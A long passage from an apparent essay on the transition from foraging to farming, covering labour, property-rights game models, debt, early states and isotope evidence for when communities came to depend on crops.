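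Harvesting experiments suggest that threshing added little work for early wheat and barley, though it may have added more for rice and millet. Removing the husks was probably harder than threshing, but people had to do that with wild cereals too. Larger grains increased the harvest without adding much work.

Extra work alone does not trap people. If threshing and manuring reduced the heir's return from 6 units to less than 5, he would have a reason to leave. Fuller and colleagues ask whether people who disliked threshing went back to gathering wild cereals. People would keep doing the extra work only if it brought larger or more reliable harvests, as Fuller and colleagues think it did, or if the population had grown too large for them to stop.

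The timing of the work may have mattered more than the amount. Wild cereals can ripen over several months, but domesticated ones ripen within one to a few weeks, and farmers had to bring in the harvest before it spoiled. In China, the early rice harvest overlapped with the season for acorns and other nuts. In the Near East, the wheat and barley harvest may have competed with the main season for hunting gazelle and onager, a wild ass. A family might have had enough labour for both farming and foraging over the whole year, but still have had to choose between them during the few weeks of harvest.

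### What archaeologists can test

Archaeologists can follow the spread of non-shattering cereals by counting the scars on ancient chaff. The counts suggest that the trait took a thousand years or more to become dominant, rather than the 20 to 200 years Fuller and colleagues had once expected. *Geographic mosaics and changing rates of cereal domestication* (Allaby, Stevens and colleagues, 2017) also describes a long process. The reason it was slow is less clear. Farmers may have added wild grain to their seed, or half-domesticated crops may have remained stable for centuries until something disturbed them. Fuller and colleagues say both explanations fit the few data points available and call for computer simulations to compare them.

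Threshing leaves chaff and weed seeds, so archaeologists could look for when it became routine, although Fuller and colleagues say that nobody had yet worked out how to recognise its beginnings. Experiments can measure how many hours each method takes. The claim that early farmers didn't foresee the extra work is much harder to test, because charred grain doesn't show what people expected.

Fuller and others returned to the subject in *Entanglements and Entrapment on the Pathway towards Domestication* (2016), a chapter in a book on the archaeology of entanglement. The archaeologist Ian Hodder developed the concept partly from his excavations at Çatalhöyük, a large settlement of early farmers in central Turkey. He argues that people come to depend on things that in turn depend on people and on other things. The walls of Çatalhöyük's mud-brick houses cracked and sagged, so families had to plaster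 them and prop them up. This took clay and timber, and getting those took more labour and cooperation with neighbours. Each solution created further tasks, and in Hodder's view this drew people deeper into settled life.

Archaeologists can test parts of this account by counting layers of plaster, identifying where the clay came from and checking whether repairs increased over time. The general theory of entanglement is harder to test because it can accommodate people either staying or leaving. The people of Çatalhöyük eventually left the main mound after more than a thousand years of repairing its houses, but one can still say that their ties had loosened. The theory would be stronger if it predicted which settlements people would abandon first.

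### How long neglected capital lasts

Fields and canals keep their value only while people maintain them. Suppose the heir in the first example leaves his field, and regrowth undoes a tenth of the remaining clearing work each year. With foraging at 5 units, he will gain by returning as long as clearing the field again would take less than 1 unit a day, half of what it took originally. He therefore has a little under seven years to return. After that he is in the same position as the forager who never had a field. If regrowth undid 30 per cent of the remaining work each year, he would have about two years, and at 1 per cent he would have 69. The same arithmetic applies to anything that wears out, including data centres.

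The times below are rough estimates, and they vary with climate and construction.

| Neglected capital | Time to lose half its value to farmers | What foragers could still use |
|---|---|---|
| Herd | Weeks to a few years | Any animals that survive in the wild |
| Earth canal | 1 to 5 years | Very little |
| Field cleared from forest | 3 to 10 years | Berries, young shoots and deer |
| Mud-brick house | 5 to 20 years | Shelter while the roof holds |
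| Orchard | 10 to 50 years | Fruit and nuts |
| Stone terrace | Decades to centuries | Wild plants on the deeper soil |

People may let this capital decay even when they could keep it up. *Labour and landscape husbandry in the Nepali mid hills* (Marquardt, Khatri and Pain, 2025) describes two villages where labour was gradually leaving the farms and the forest was returning, which undermined earlier generations' improvements. Although people had inherited this farmland, too few stayed to maintain it.

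A community that planned to give up farming could also avoid much of the loss if it stopped clearing new fields, let its canals silt up in the last years of farming and ate its herds. The valley's workforce of 400 would have to shrink gradually for about 80 years before foraging could feed everyone. Few canals or mud-brick houses would last that long without repair, so each generation would have to decide whether to rebuild them. Stone terraces could last the full 80 years, and might draw some of the descendants back to farming.

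## Storage, property and the rules built on them

Someone who inherits a cleared field has a reason to stay only if the neighbours let him keep the harvest. In many foraging camps they would not have, because everyone expected a share of any large catch and would have expected a share of a full granary too. Farmers needed rules that let them keep food, and people who lived by those rules may have found farming hard to leave.

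### Stores before farms

In 1982 the anthropologist James Woodburn contrasted delayed-return economies with immediate-return ones, such as that of the Hadza, in which people eat most food within days of getting it and own little that took long to make. P2P Foundation's *Immediate Return vs. Delayed Return Societies* quotes his list of the assets people hold in delayed-return economies. It includes equipment that takes a lot of work, such as boats and nets; stored food; wild plants or herds that people have improved by tending; and men's rights over female relatives, whom they give in marriage to other men.

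Farmers always have a delayed-return economy, but so do many foragers. Testart argued in *The Significance of Food Storage Among Hunter-Gatherers* (1982) that the main social divide runs between people who store food on a large scale and people who don't, whether or not they farm. Foragers who gather a seasonal glut and live on it for months tend to settle down, live at high densities and become unequal, much as farmers do. On the north-west coast of North America, people who grew no food crops lived on dried salmon and had nobles and slaves. But storage does not always lead to such inequality. Darmangeat's *Surplus, storage and the emergence of wealth* contrasts these societies with the Iroquois, who stored maize but had no comparable differences in wealth.

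If Testart is right, a farming village that went back to wild food might have kept most of its rules, as long as it could store acorns or fish instead of barley. The rules would have made it hard to give up storing food, but not to give up growing it. Only villages with no wild food worth storing would have had to give up storage along with farming.

The oldest known granaries fit this view. Kuijt and Finlayson's *Evidence for food storage and predomestication granaries 11,000 years ago* describes buildings at Dhra', near the Dead Sea in Jordan, dating from about 11,300 to 11,175 years ago. Their raised floors let air circulate and kept rodents out. Four of the village's ten buildings were granaries, and the village lasted about a century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oldest known granaries found near Dead Sea*. Domesticated crops appeared at least a thousand years later.

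The contents of the granaries are less certain. Science News' *Ancient granaries preceded the Agricultural Revolution* reports that the excavators found traces of barley husk in one of them, but no whole grains. Kuijt and Finlayson took the granaries as support for the idea that people were already cultivating wild cereals, but *Large granaries and pre-domestication cultivation*, a 2009 post on an archaeobotany blog, notes that they did not present the plant evidence in detail. Later research makes cultivation less likely. According to Bowles and Bogaard (2023), in *Can Marshall plus Malthus explain the evolution of ancient societies*, the weeds found with cereals at sites of this period resemble those in untilled wild stands. They date yearly tilling in the region to after about 8500 BC, at least seven centuries after the granaries. The people of Dhra' may therefore have been foragers who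 stored what they gathered.

The granaries stood between the houses, so the villagers may have owned the grain together, although a single family could also have owned a granary on shared ground. Stores inside houses are better evidence of private ownership. Bowles and Bogaard report that indoor stores became common along with yearly tilling, in large villages of similar houses.

### Why sharing discourages sowing

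About half a century ago, two men of the Batek, a foraging people in Malaysia, planted some rice in their group's territory. When it ripened, the other Batek harvested it. Under Batek rules, anyone who got a large amount of food had to share it with the whole camp, so the two planters ended up with no more than anyone else, and they gave up farming.

Bowles and Choi (2019), in *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property*, argue that so few foragers became farmers independently because farming depends on property rights. A forager who shares a deer loses part of a day's work, while a farmer who shares a harvest loses part of the seed and months of work that went into it. He will sow only if he expects others to let him keep the crop, and they will respect his claim only if enough of them want the same protection for themselves.

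Crops are also easier to claim than wild food. Bowles and Choi cite an estimate that one hectare of wheat in early Neolithic Europe could supply more than two-thirds of the calories a family of five needed in a year. Recent foragers thought to resemble those of the late ice age used about 6,000 hectares for every five people. A family could watch over one hectare of wheat, but it could not guard 6,000 hectares or prove that a deer there belonged to it.

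### A game with two stable outcomes

Bowles and Choi extend a game that the biologist John Maynard Smith devised. In its simplest form, two people meet over an item of food worth 4 units, and each is equally likely to have found it. They can split it, one can give way, or they can fight. The winner of a fight gets the food and the loser suffers an injury equivalent to losing 8 units, so two people who fight average (4 − 8) / 2, or −2 each.

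Suppose everyone would fight to keep what they find but leaves other people's finds alone. Nobody has to fight, and each person gets 4 half the time and nothing the other half, for an average of 2. A lone sharer splits his own finds and gets none of theirs, so he averages 1. A lone fighter keeps all of his own finds but loses enough in fights over other people's that he also averages 1. Neither gains by breaking the rule, so respect for possession is stable.

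Sharing is not stable without punishment. In a camp where everyone shares and gets 2, a person who keeps what he finds but still accepts half of what others find gets 3 on average. Bowles and Choi therefore assume that sharers fight anyone known to have refused to share, just as members of many small societies punish hoarders. With this change, the average results are as follows.

| A person who | Among sharers | Among people who respect possession |
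|---|---|---|
| Shares, and fights those who refuse | 2 | 1 |
| Respects possession | −1 | 2 |

Now both ways of living are stable. If *b* is the proportion of people who respect possession, a sharer averages 2 − *b* and a person who respects possession averages 3*b* − 1. These averages are equal when *b* is three-quarters. In a village of 40 households that respect possession, one household that goes back to sharing loses half its income, and so do the second and third if they follow separately. But if eleven households go back to sharing together, they do better than the other 29, who then have a reason to join them.

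The example also shows that returning to sharing can take fewer households than leaving it. Property takes hold only if more than 30 of the 40 households adopt it, but once it has, eleven switching back are enough to restore sharing. This holds whatever the value of the food, because the tipping point in Bowles and Choi's equations is always above one half. Property rules are therefore a strong barrier for one household but a much weaker one for a group that can act together.

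### What farming adds to the game

In the full model, people also choose between farming and foraging. Suppose a forager brings in 4 units, while a farmer harvests 4.8 but must save 1.2 for seed, leaving 3.6. The seed is then a third of what remains, a ratio Bowles and Choi think may have held for early cereals.

Where people share food, a forager keeps 2 units of his own. A farmer keeps 2.4 units after giving away half of his harvest, but he needs 1.2 of those for seed, so he is left with 1.2 and has no reason to farm. Where people respect possession, farming can be the better choice even though it produces less, because people quarrel less over crops. If neighbours dispute one wild item in five but only one crop in twenty, a farming household has 3.2 units after the average losses from fights.

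If this household goes back to foraging but still follows the village's rules, it has about 2.7. If it also tries to restore sharing by itself, it has 1.2. But if all the households forage and share, each has 4, provided there is enough wild food for everyone. Every household would gain if they all went back together, but one that went back alone would lose, as an AI developer might if it slowed down and its rivals did not.

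These numbers make farming look more productive than the evidence suggests. Bowles and Choi compare growing 15 cereals by simple methods with how five groups of recent foragers got their food. The farmers got only 63 per cent as many calories for each hour of work. If the farmer's 3.6 units fell to 63 per cent of the forager's 4, farming would be the better choice only if people fought over at least a quarter of all wild food, even if nobody ever disputed a crop. Foragers are unlikely to have fought that often. However, Bowles and Choi note that these are averages, and that a small plot on the best soil could have yielded more for the same work than the poorest wild foods.

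### Simulations, sites and rival accounts

Bowles and Choi first tested a version of the idea in *Coevolution of farming and private property during the early Holocene* (2013), by simulating many individuals who could change both their rules and their way of getting food. According to a summary by the Santa Fe Institute (2013), where Bowles works, they found that farming and property developed together and that neither could bring about the other alone. By 2019, Bowles and Choi had changed their minds about the order. They now think that some settled foragers had private property before anyone farmed, and that farmers extended the same rules to their crops.

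Their best examples come from areas where wild food was plentiful and stayed in one place. At Huaca Prieta on the coast of Peru, people fished with nets and floats that families or individuals probably owned, and only later grew crops such as lima beans and avocados. People in parts of California had firm rights over boats, stores and fishing gear but did not farm before Europeans arrived, which shows that property does not commit people to agriculture.

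The model also allows false starts. By chance, enough people may respect possession to make farming worthwhile, but too few for the rule to last. When the rule fails, the new farmers go back to foraging. Bowles and Choi suggested a possible case, Ohalo II, a site in the Levant where people seemed to have cultivated cereals 23,000 years ago. Bowles and Bogaard report that a later study of the weeds found no sign of tilling there, so the people there were probably not farmers who returned to foraging.

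In *Economic Prehistory*, the economists Dow and Reed explain early farming without relying on private property. They argue that the cold, dry Younger Dryas crowded foragers into the few good sites that remained. Each group then divided its members' labour to produce as much food as possible, and this came to include some planting. Bowles and Bogaard point out that these farmers should have gone back to foraging when the climate improved and people could spread out again. Dow and Reed reply that by then farmers had become more productive with practice. Bowles and Bogaard doubt that this could have happened so fast, since many thousands of years later simple farming still produced less food per hour than foraging. If groups could organise their work as well as Dow and Reed assume, they could also have agreed to stop farming.

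*The Socioecology of Territory Size and a "Work-Around" Hypothesis* is closer to Bowles and Choi. It proposes that people found it harder to control their own food while still cooperating with others as groups grew larger, and that they farmed where farming eased this conflict better than foraging did, even if it produced no more food. On this account, a group that found another way to ease the conflict would have less reason to keep farming.

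All of these accounts rely on guesses about rules that left few physical traces. Bowles and Choi start from foragers who shared widely, as many recent ones do. *The Evolution of Equality* (2024) questions whether recent egalitarian foragers are a good model of the distant past. If some ice-age groups already had private property, early farmers had less to change, and giving up farming would not have meant going back to universal sharing.

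The choice between sharing and property is also less stark than in the game. At Çatalhöyük, about 9,000 years ago, families kept farmed food in stores that were hard to reach but displayed the remains of their hunts in open areas, where they presumably shared the meat. Many recent peoples share hunted meat widely but keep what they grow or buy for their own families. Bowles and Choi accept that a mixed economy could last indefinitely under such rules, but they did not explore this possibility. A family that could keep its barley and still take part in sharing meat could have shifted gradually towards hunting.

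### Inheritance, marriage and debt

Inheritance and marriage can also keep a household in place once its neighbours recognise property. A son who expects to inherit a field at 40 has a reason to work on it at 20, and he may lose his claim if he leaves. In many farming and herding societies, a groom's family gives livestock or other goods to the bride's family. A young man may need his father's animals to marry, and may owe help to the relatives who contributed. If he leaves to forage, he may have to give up the marriage as well as the field.

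Debt ties people to the next harvest more directly. Lenders in ancient Babylonia commonly charged interest of a third on barley loans. A family that borrowed 300 litres to eat and sow owed 400 after the harvest, which it could hardly repay in wild food. Ritual feasts at sowing and harvest also require households to be present and contribute food on set dates. A family that was away hunting at harvest time could lose its standing as well as its crop.

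In a small village, gossip and the threat of losing friends may be enough to make people keep such promises. *Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins* describes how mediators came to enforce property rights among farmers, and how states later backed agreements with force. A state may pursue a debtor who has moved far enough away to escape his bad reputation.

These ties probably strengthened an existing reliance on crops. Nobody can date most of them to before the invention of writing, and large debts in barley make sense only where barley is already a staple. Unequal control of land also took time to develop. *The economics of early inequality* describes a change over some ten thousand years, from mobile bands that shared food to societies in which elites controlled access to land and passed on their privileges. At Abu Hureyra, one of the earliest farming villages in Syria, the houses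 and burials show no sign of political ranks.

### Officials who live on grain

The political scientist James Scott argues that grain suited early states especially well. It ripens above ground and all at once, so a tax collector can see the crop, estimate its size and arrive at harvest. Roots are harder to tax because they can stay in the soil for months, and wild food is harder to tax because it is scattered. Officials who lived on stored grain therefore had a reason to keep people settled and sowing. Bowles and Choi cite Scott's evidence that later states forced mobile peoples and root growers to settle and plant cereals.

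Scott also stresses that people often ran away from early states. Rulers responded by punishing flight and replacing lost workers with captives. In the eighteenth century BC, the laws of Hammurabi, king of Babylon, set the death penalty for hiding a runaway slave. Someone who might have survived in the hills could therefore be too afraid to leave, or find nobody willing to help on the way.

But such officials came far too late to explain why people first depended on farming. According to Bowles and Bogaard, the first states appeared on average 4,800 years after the first farming in the regions that developed both. People in highland New Guinea farmed for more than 7,000 years without a state, until Europeans colonised the island. Early states were also often weak. Bowles and Bogaard quote the archaeologist Gil Stein, who found that Mesopotamian states seldom managed to take large surpluses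 from the countryside for long.

### Changing the rules together

In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), David Graeber and David Wengrow argue that scholars have underestimated how freely people in the past changed their institutions. In one of their examples, peoples of the North American plains, such as the Cheyenne and Lakota, gave some men the power to whip or fine anyone who endangered the summer bison hunt. They lost this power when the hunt ended and the bands separated. In another, Inuit families spent the summer in small groups under a father's authority, with firm rules about property, and the winter in large houses where they shared much more. The Nambikwara of Brazil spent part of the year gardening in villages and part of it foraging in small bands.

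People who lived under two sets of rules each year knew that neither was inevitable. Graeber and Wengrow conclude that communities could experiment with farming, leave it or refuse it, and that a growing food supply did not force them into hierarchy. *Egalitarianism* (Laws, 2022) similarly describes equality as something people work to achieve, with mixed success, and argues that more of it is possible almost everywhere.

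Seasonal changes fit the game well. A household that starts sharing before the others loses by it, but when the whole camp changes rules at the first snow, nobody has to go first. Households can therefore use a calendar or a meeting to solve a problem they cannot solve separately. This matters more as villages grow. If each household has a 10 per cent chance of trying to share in a given year, whatever the others do, a village of 12 households that needs at least four to try together will reach that number about once in 39 years. A village of 100 that needs at least 26 will reach it about once in 240,000 years. Bowles and Choi admit that large villages would almost never change by accident, and suggest that they may have changed through "deliberation among peers", perhaps in the communal buildings that archaeologists have found in early villages.

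Graeber and Wengrow argue convincingly that people could choose their rules, but less convincingly about how far that choice extended. Most of their seasonal examples come from recent peoples, and excavations rarely show whether a change was deliberate. The Plains and Inuit cases also involve people who moved with the animals and had no fields to divide. A hunt leader's family loses little if his powers are suspended until next summer, but a farmer whose ownership of a field is suspended in March may lose the year's food. The people who gain most from a rule may also refuse to change it, particularly if they own the land and command the armed men.

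Even so, communities and rulers have removed ties that individuals could not. Babylonian kings sometimes cancelled many private debts by decree, as Ammisaduqa did in the seventeenth century BC. A farmer who could not repay his barley debt could then start again without running away. Such decrees freed people from their creditors but left them under the king, who still wanted taxes. A village under his rule could agree to share its land and stores, but it could not stop growing grain for him without his consent or a way to get beyond his reach.

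A village with no king had more freedom. If wild food could still feed everyone, it could have ended private claims to fields, divided the stores and gone back to foraging within a season or two. With 400 workers in the valley, it could have made the same decision, but there would have been wild food for only 180.

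## When farming stopped being optional

Archaeologists cannot directly date when a community outgrew foraging, because nobody can count the people who lived in a valley 6,000 years ago or measure the wild food available to them. But they can find out roughly what people ate. If population growth and the other mechanisms did prevent a return to foraging, people should have grown crops for a long time before depending on them, and seldom stopped depending on them afterward.

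### Reading diet from bones and rubbish

Part of a person's diet leaves a chemical record in the bones. Maize uses a form of photosynthesis called C4, which leaves it with more of the heavy isotope carbon-13 than C3 plants such as wheat, potatoes and nearly all trees. People who eat maize, or animals that ate it, build this carbon into their bones. Laboratories report carbon-13 levels as negative numbers, with values closer to zero indicating more carbon-13. Nitrogen's heavy isotope builds up along the food chain, so people who eat a lot of meat or fish have higher values than people who eat mostly plants.

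Suppose the bones of someone who never ate maize measure −21, and those of someone who ate only maize measure −6. A skeleton at −16.5 is 30 per cent of the way between them, which suggests that maize made up about 30 per cent of the diet. But laboratories usually test collagen, which the body builds mainly from the protein in food, and maize contains little protein. A woman who got half her calories from maize and most of her protein from deer would seem to have eaten much less maize than she did. Carbon in the mineral part of bone reflects the whole diet better.

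A larger problem is that researchers cannot tell barley from acorns by their carbon isotopes, because both are C3 plants. Carbon isotopes therefore work best for maize in places with few other C4 foods, and are little help in working out when people in south-west Asia came to rely on wheat.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon in bone | Maize among C3 foods | Whether C3 plants were wild or grown |
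| Nitrogen in bone | Roughly how much meat or fish people ate | Whether they hunted or herded the animals |
| Charred seeds and chaff | Which plants people used, and domestication traits | Roots, leaves and anything that never burned |
| Animal bones | Which species people killed | All plant food, and often the difference between pigs and wild boar |
| Pollen | Forest clearing, and possibly cereals | The difference between cereals and some wild grasses |
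| Fats in pottery | Milk, and therefore herds | Food that people did not put in pots |

All these methods also tend to detect a practice late. Lancelotti, Zurro and colleagues (2016) point out in *Resilience of small-scale societies' livelihoods* that archaeologists can see farming only once it is well established.

### The delay in south-west Asia

*Let's go fishing* describes two delays between the first cultivation and full farming. Wheat, barley and rice were cultivated for as long as 2,000 to 4,000 years before nearly all the plants kept their ripe grain on the ear. Thousands of years also passed between the first domesticated plants and economies based mainly on them. The two delays probably overlapped, so adding them would exaggerate the total.

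The length of the first delay depends on when cultivation began. If Bowles and Bogaard are right that people at the earliest sites gathered cereals from untilled wild stands, the first delay was shorter than many archaeologists think. The estimate of the second delay is more certain, because that delay starts with grain that had visibly changed.

Farming probably did not spread steadily during this time. *Synchronous Environmental and Cultural Change in the Emergence of Agricultural Economies* (Borrell, Junno and Barceló, 2015) compared radiocarbon dates and artefacts from sites in the northern Levant and found a sharp cultural break about 10,000 years ago, at the same time as a short period of unstable climate. The change in artefacts does not show that anyone returned to wild food, since people may have moved away or changed how they made their tools.

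### Maize in Belize

The best measurements come from two rock shelters in the Maya Mountains of Belize, where people buried their dead for thousands of years. In *Early isotopic evidence for maize as a staple grain in the Americas*, Kennett, Prufer and colleagues (2020) used carbon isotopes from 52 dated skeletons to find out when maize became a staple there. They found no clear sign that anyone ate maize before about 4,700 years ago. Between 4,700 and 4,000 years ago, it made up about 30 per cent of some people's diet. After that it made up more than 70 per cent, as it did among later Maya farmers.

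Starch on stone tools suggests that people in the region were processing maize by perhaps 6,500 years ago, according to *South-to-north migration preceded the advent of intensive farming in the Maya region* (Kennett, Lipson and colleagues, 2022). Lake and wetland sediments show that people cleared land for maize after about 5,600 years ago. People therefore used maize for between 1,600 and 2,500 years before it became their staple.

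Kennett, Lipson and colleagues analysed DNA from 20 individuals in the shelters and found that migrants from the south contributed more than half the ancestry of everyone who lived there after about 5,600 years ago. The migrants may have brought maize farming with them, but maize was not yet their staple food. The people buried between 5,600 and 3,700 years ago are genetically alike, so the change in diet seems to have happened among the migrants' descendants, some 900 years after the migration. More productive maize appeared in the region at about the time the diet changed, so people may have eaten more of it because it had become worth growing, whether or not they were short of wild food.

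For several centuries, neighbours seem to have eaten very different amounts of maize. Prufer, Robinson and Kennett (2021), in *Terminal Pleistocene through Middle Holocene Occupations in Southeastern Mesoamerica*, list ten skeletons from the transitional period. Carbon values in their collagen range from −20.9 in a teenager to −13.1 in a child of six or seven. On the rough scale above, the teenager ate almost no maize, while the child got about half its protein from maize or animals that had eaten it. This suggests that some people could still live without maize. But seven of the ten were children aged three or younger, whose bones partly reflect their mothers' diet and milk, so there is little direct evidence about adults.

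Neff, Busquets-Vass and colleagues tested 39 people from the shelters and two Maya towns (*Nutritional adaptations to early maize cultivation*, 2026). They measured carbon in separate amino acids, including lysine, which people must get from food. Maize contains so little lysine that an adult would need more than 6 kilograms of dry maize a day to get enough. Maize carbon in a person's lysine therefore probably came mostly from animals that had eaten maize. Neff and colleagues conclude that people were eating such animals by 6,100 years ago, some 2,000 years before they relied on maize. The animals could have been wild, since deer that fed in the fields would leave the same trace.

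The people who lived between 6,100 and 3,000 years ago got an average of 23 per cent of their protein from maize or maize-fed animals, with individual estimates from 11 to 54 per cent. Those who lived later got an average of 80 per cent, with estimates from 61 to 87 per cent. The lowest figures are weak evidence that people ate maize, because statistical models of this kind rarely produce estimates of zero. The gap between the groups is better evidence that dependence lasted, since none of the 21 later people fell within the earlier range. However, a sample of 21 people spread over 1,900 years could easily miss a few generations who ate less maize, and some of the 21 came from towns, where people were especially likely to live on it.

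### Potatoes by Lake Titicaca, herds by the Baltic

People around Lake Titicaca, about 3,800 metres above sea level in the Andes, took up farming and herding between about 5,300 and 3,000 years ago. In *Altiplano agricultural origins was a process of economic resilience, not hardship*, Flores-Blanco, Hall and colleagues (2025) studied 16 individuals from that period. They estimate that C3 plants supplied about 84 per cent of dietary protein, the same as among foragers who had lived there between 9,000 and 6,500 years ago. The researchers had expected nitrogen values to fall as meat became scarcer and people turned to plants.

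This is good evidence against the idea that a shortage of meat pushed these people into farming, but much weaker evidence of when they came to depend on farming. Wild and cultivated potatoes and quinoa are all C3 plants, so a family that switched from digging up wild potatoes to planting its own could have the same isotopes as before. Seeds are more informative. At the village of Jiskairumoko, archaeologists found at least 38 quinoa seeds with the large size and thin coat of domesticated plants. But tubers rarely survive, so seeds cannot show how much of the diet people grew. Isotopes also cannot show how many people the land was feeding, because each person's balance of plants and meat could have stayed the same while the population grew far beyond what wild food could support.

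Migrant herders of the Corded Ware culture brought farming to Estonia and Latvia in the third millennium BC, when local people lived by hunting, fishing and gathering. *Parallel worlds and mixed economies* (Oras, Tõrv and colleagues, 2023) combined isotopes from 49 individuals with fats from 199 pottery samples. Of 64 Corded Ware samples with usable measurements, seven or eight contained milk fat and 22 contained traces of fish or other aquatic food, so the herders were living partly on wild food. Oras and colleagues found no sign that the local foragers adopted livestock, and the two ways of life continued side by side for at least a millennium.

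They found no securely dated cereal grains either. Cereal-type pollen appears in the area long before the herders, but local wild grasses produce similar pollen. The evidence on livestock is also incomplete. Fat from a cow looks the same as fat from a wild ruminant unless it comes from milk, so the foragers could have eaten an occasional cow undetected. But they evidently did not need herds, even though their neighbours had them for forty generations.

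### A lasting mixture or a rapid change

The archaeologist Bruce Smith argues that such mixtures were a way of life in their own right, and he called them low-level food production. According to *Let's go fishing*, he set the upper limit at 30 to 50 per cent of a year's calories from domesticated species. He included people who managed wild plants or animals without domesticating them. Smith argues that the long survival of these economies in many environments shows they worked well. On his scale, some people in Belize had only just reached the lower limit 4,700 years ago.

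The economist Frederic Pryor similarly argued in *From Foraging to Farming: The So-Called "Neolithic Revolution"* (2004) that agriculture was quite consistent with nomadic hunting and gathering. A band could, for example, sow a patch, move on and return for the harvest. He thought the exact origins of farming mattered less than why some societies greatly increased their dependence on it between 10,000 and 2,000 years ago. Svizzero and Tisdell (2015), in *The Persistence of Hunting and Gathering Economies*, add that some mixed economies were stable end-points. They also quote a !Kung man who, when an anthropologist asked why he did not farm, replied, "Why should we plant, when there are so many mongongo nuts in the world?"

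A mixture of farming and foraging that lasted 2,000 years across a region may not have lasted that long in any one village. Some villages could have taken up crops and dropped them several times while the regional average barely changed. Lancelotti and colleagues think such shifts were common. Whether villages kept a steady mixture or switched back and forth, farming would have remained optional for a long time.

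In *How the West Was Lost*, Rowley-Conwy (2004) argues that Britain, Ireland and southern Scandinavia had no such period. Farming reached them around 4000 BC, about 1,500 years after it reached the interior of temperate Europe. By 2004, many archaeologists thought that people there had begun building monuments quite suddenly but were still mainly nomadic foragers, who kept crops and livestock largely for feasts and ritual. Rowley-Conwy suspects that this view appealed to them because it attributed the monuments to new ideas rather than new food. He argues instead that the first farmers settled permanently and lived mainly on crops and livestock, after a change that was "rapid and probably traumatic".

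Rowley-Conwy examines the supposed signs that foragers were moving towards farming before 4000 BC. The pottery with grain impressions from Löddesborg in Sweden came from a badly disturbed site. Some archaeologists thought healed wounds on pig bones showed that people had managed the animals, but he replies that the wounds show "close contact with arrows rather than with swineherds". He accepts that the cattle bones foragers had at Ferriter's Cove in Ireland were domestic, since the island had no wild cattle, but a few bones don't show that the foragers kept a herd.

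His case against a slow move to farming is strong, but it is less certain that the change was complete everywhere. Lancelotti and colleagues cite evidence from central and northern Europe of people moving between wild and farmed food during the transition. Either way, a rapid change in Britain around 4000 BC is compatible with a slow one in south-west Asia, where farmers had already spent thousands of years domesticating the crops and animals that later reached Britain. Importing a crop did not always speed up the change, since the first maize to reach Belize was less productive than later kinds.

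People can also adopt a farmed diet quickly without being locked into it right away. If 60 workers moved into the empty valley and lived entirely on barley, they could still switch to wild food the next year. Britain's first farmers may have been in a similar position until their numbers grew.

### Why recent economies fall into clusters

If mixed economies were unstable, most societies should live mainly on wild food or mainly on farmed food, with few in between. *Let's go fishing* tests how common mixtures are, using 1,290 societies from the Ethnographic Atlas, a database of anthropologists' descriptions. Only some combinations of food sources occur repeatedly. A quarter of the societies count as mixed, and all of the mixed types include fishing. The classification uses information entropy, which is zero when all food comes from one source and highest when every source contributes equally.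 The mixed group may therefore include people who hunted, fished and gathered in similar proportions but grew nothing, so the figure doesn't show how many societies combined farming with foraging.

Isaac Ullah, Ian Kuijt and Jacob Freeman looked for an explanation in dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how systems change and settle. In this theory, an attractor is a state that a system returns to after a small disturbance, and a repellor is one that it moves away from. Mainly wild and mainly farmed diets could both be attractors, as forest and scrub were in the model of shifting cultivation. According to Archaeology Magazine, the researchers expected some combinations of environment and ways of getting food to be stable and others not, and found that resource density, mobility and population size mattered. *ASU archaeologist uses new methods to explore how humans became farmers*,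 from ASU News, says only that such variables "might have affected the transition". Bowles and Choi's property model also has two stable outcomes, so we would expect clusters under it too.

But clusters can form without two stable states. Arctic hunters and rice farmers in a river delta may each have only one sensible way to live. Many farming societies also descend from a few groups that spread, so counting them separately exaggerates how often people settled on farming independently. Farmers may have absorbed or displaced the mixed economies near them before anthropologists arrived. Svizzero and Tisdell report that foragers still occupied a third of the globe in AD 1500, including all of Australia and most of North America, but made up only about 1 per cent of the world's people.

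A survey at one date also cannot show whether societies between foraging and farming stay there. If every society spent 2,500 years of a 10,000-year history moving from one to the other, a survey at a random date would find about a quarter of them in between, even if none stayed there for good. Better evidence of two stable states would be similar communities on similar land, some of which settled into foraging and others into farming, and which returned to the same way of life after a disturbance. The Baltic foragers and herders come close, but they had different ancestors and traditions, which could explain their different ways of life just as well.

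### Dating the point of no return

A community can no longer return to foraging once its population outgrows what foraging can feed. The share of crops in the diet is an indirect guide to when that happened. People who get 30 per cent of their food from crops would have to gather about 1.4 times as much wild food as they already do to replace them. At 70 per cent, they would need about 3.3 times as much. Many landscapes could probably have supplied the first increase, but fewer the second.

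On this reasoning, farming most likely stopped being optional in Belize between 4,700 and 4,000 years ago, or later if the forest still held plenty of uneaten food. The date also depends on what counts as a staple. UC Santa Barbara's *The Roots of a Staple Crop* says that maize had become a staple by 4,700 years ago, when only some people were eating much of it, whereas Kennett and colleagues call it a persistent staple only after 4,000 years ago. In south-west Asia, the date is probably uncertain by millennia, because isotopes cannot distinguish wheat from most wild plants. In north-west Europe, relying on diet would give too early a date if the first farmers were few and still surrounded by forest.

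The 700 years in Belize were about 28 generations, so a steady rise from 30 to 70 per cent would have been less than one and a half percentage points per generation, too little for anyone to notice among good and bad harvests. But the change may have been more sudden. *Toward a theory of non-linear transitions from foraging to farming* (2015) describes a model in which a little farming saves people effort over a few years but leaves them open to abrupt change over decades, after some rare event. If that happened in Belize, one person might have lived through most of the change.

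A failed harvest would have been the clearest warning that a community depended on farming. In the valley, 150 workers who lost their barley could survive on wild food if they still knew how to forage, but 250 could not. The community would therefore discover its dependence only after it had grown too large to live without barley. Even then, people might blame their hunger on the weather, since a drought that killed the barley would probably leave fewer acorns too.

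## Groups that went back to foraging

People in several parts of the world gave up or lost their crops and lived without them for centuries. If the five mechanisms explain why most farmers could not do this, those mechanisms should have been weak or absent in the groups that did. Above all, those groups should have had few people to feed.

The evidence is stronger for some cases than for others. Archaeologists often have good evidence either that a people once farmed or that they later lived mainly on wild food, but can only guess at the other.

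### Britain after the first farmers

Farmers brought wheat and barley to Britain around 4000 BC. Stevens and Fuller (2012), in *Did Neolithic farming fail?*, argued that most people on the British mainland had stopped growing these cereals within seven centuries. They collected more than 700 radiocarbon dates measured directly on crops and wild plant foods from the British Isles. Each date is a range of probable years, so they added the ranges together and interpreted a century with many dates as having more people, or more of that food. Cereal dates are plentiful after 4000 BC, but there are hardly any between about 3350 and 2300 BC, while dates on hazelnut shells continue throughout.

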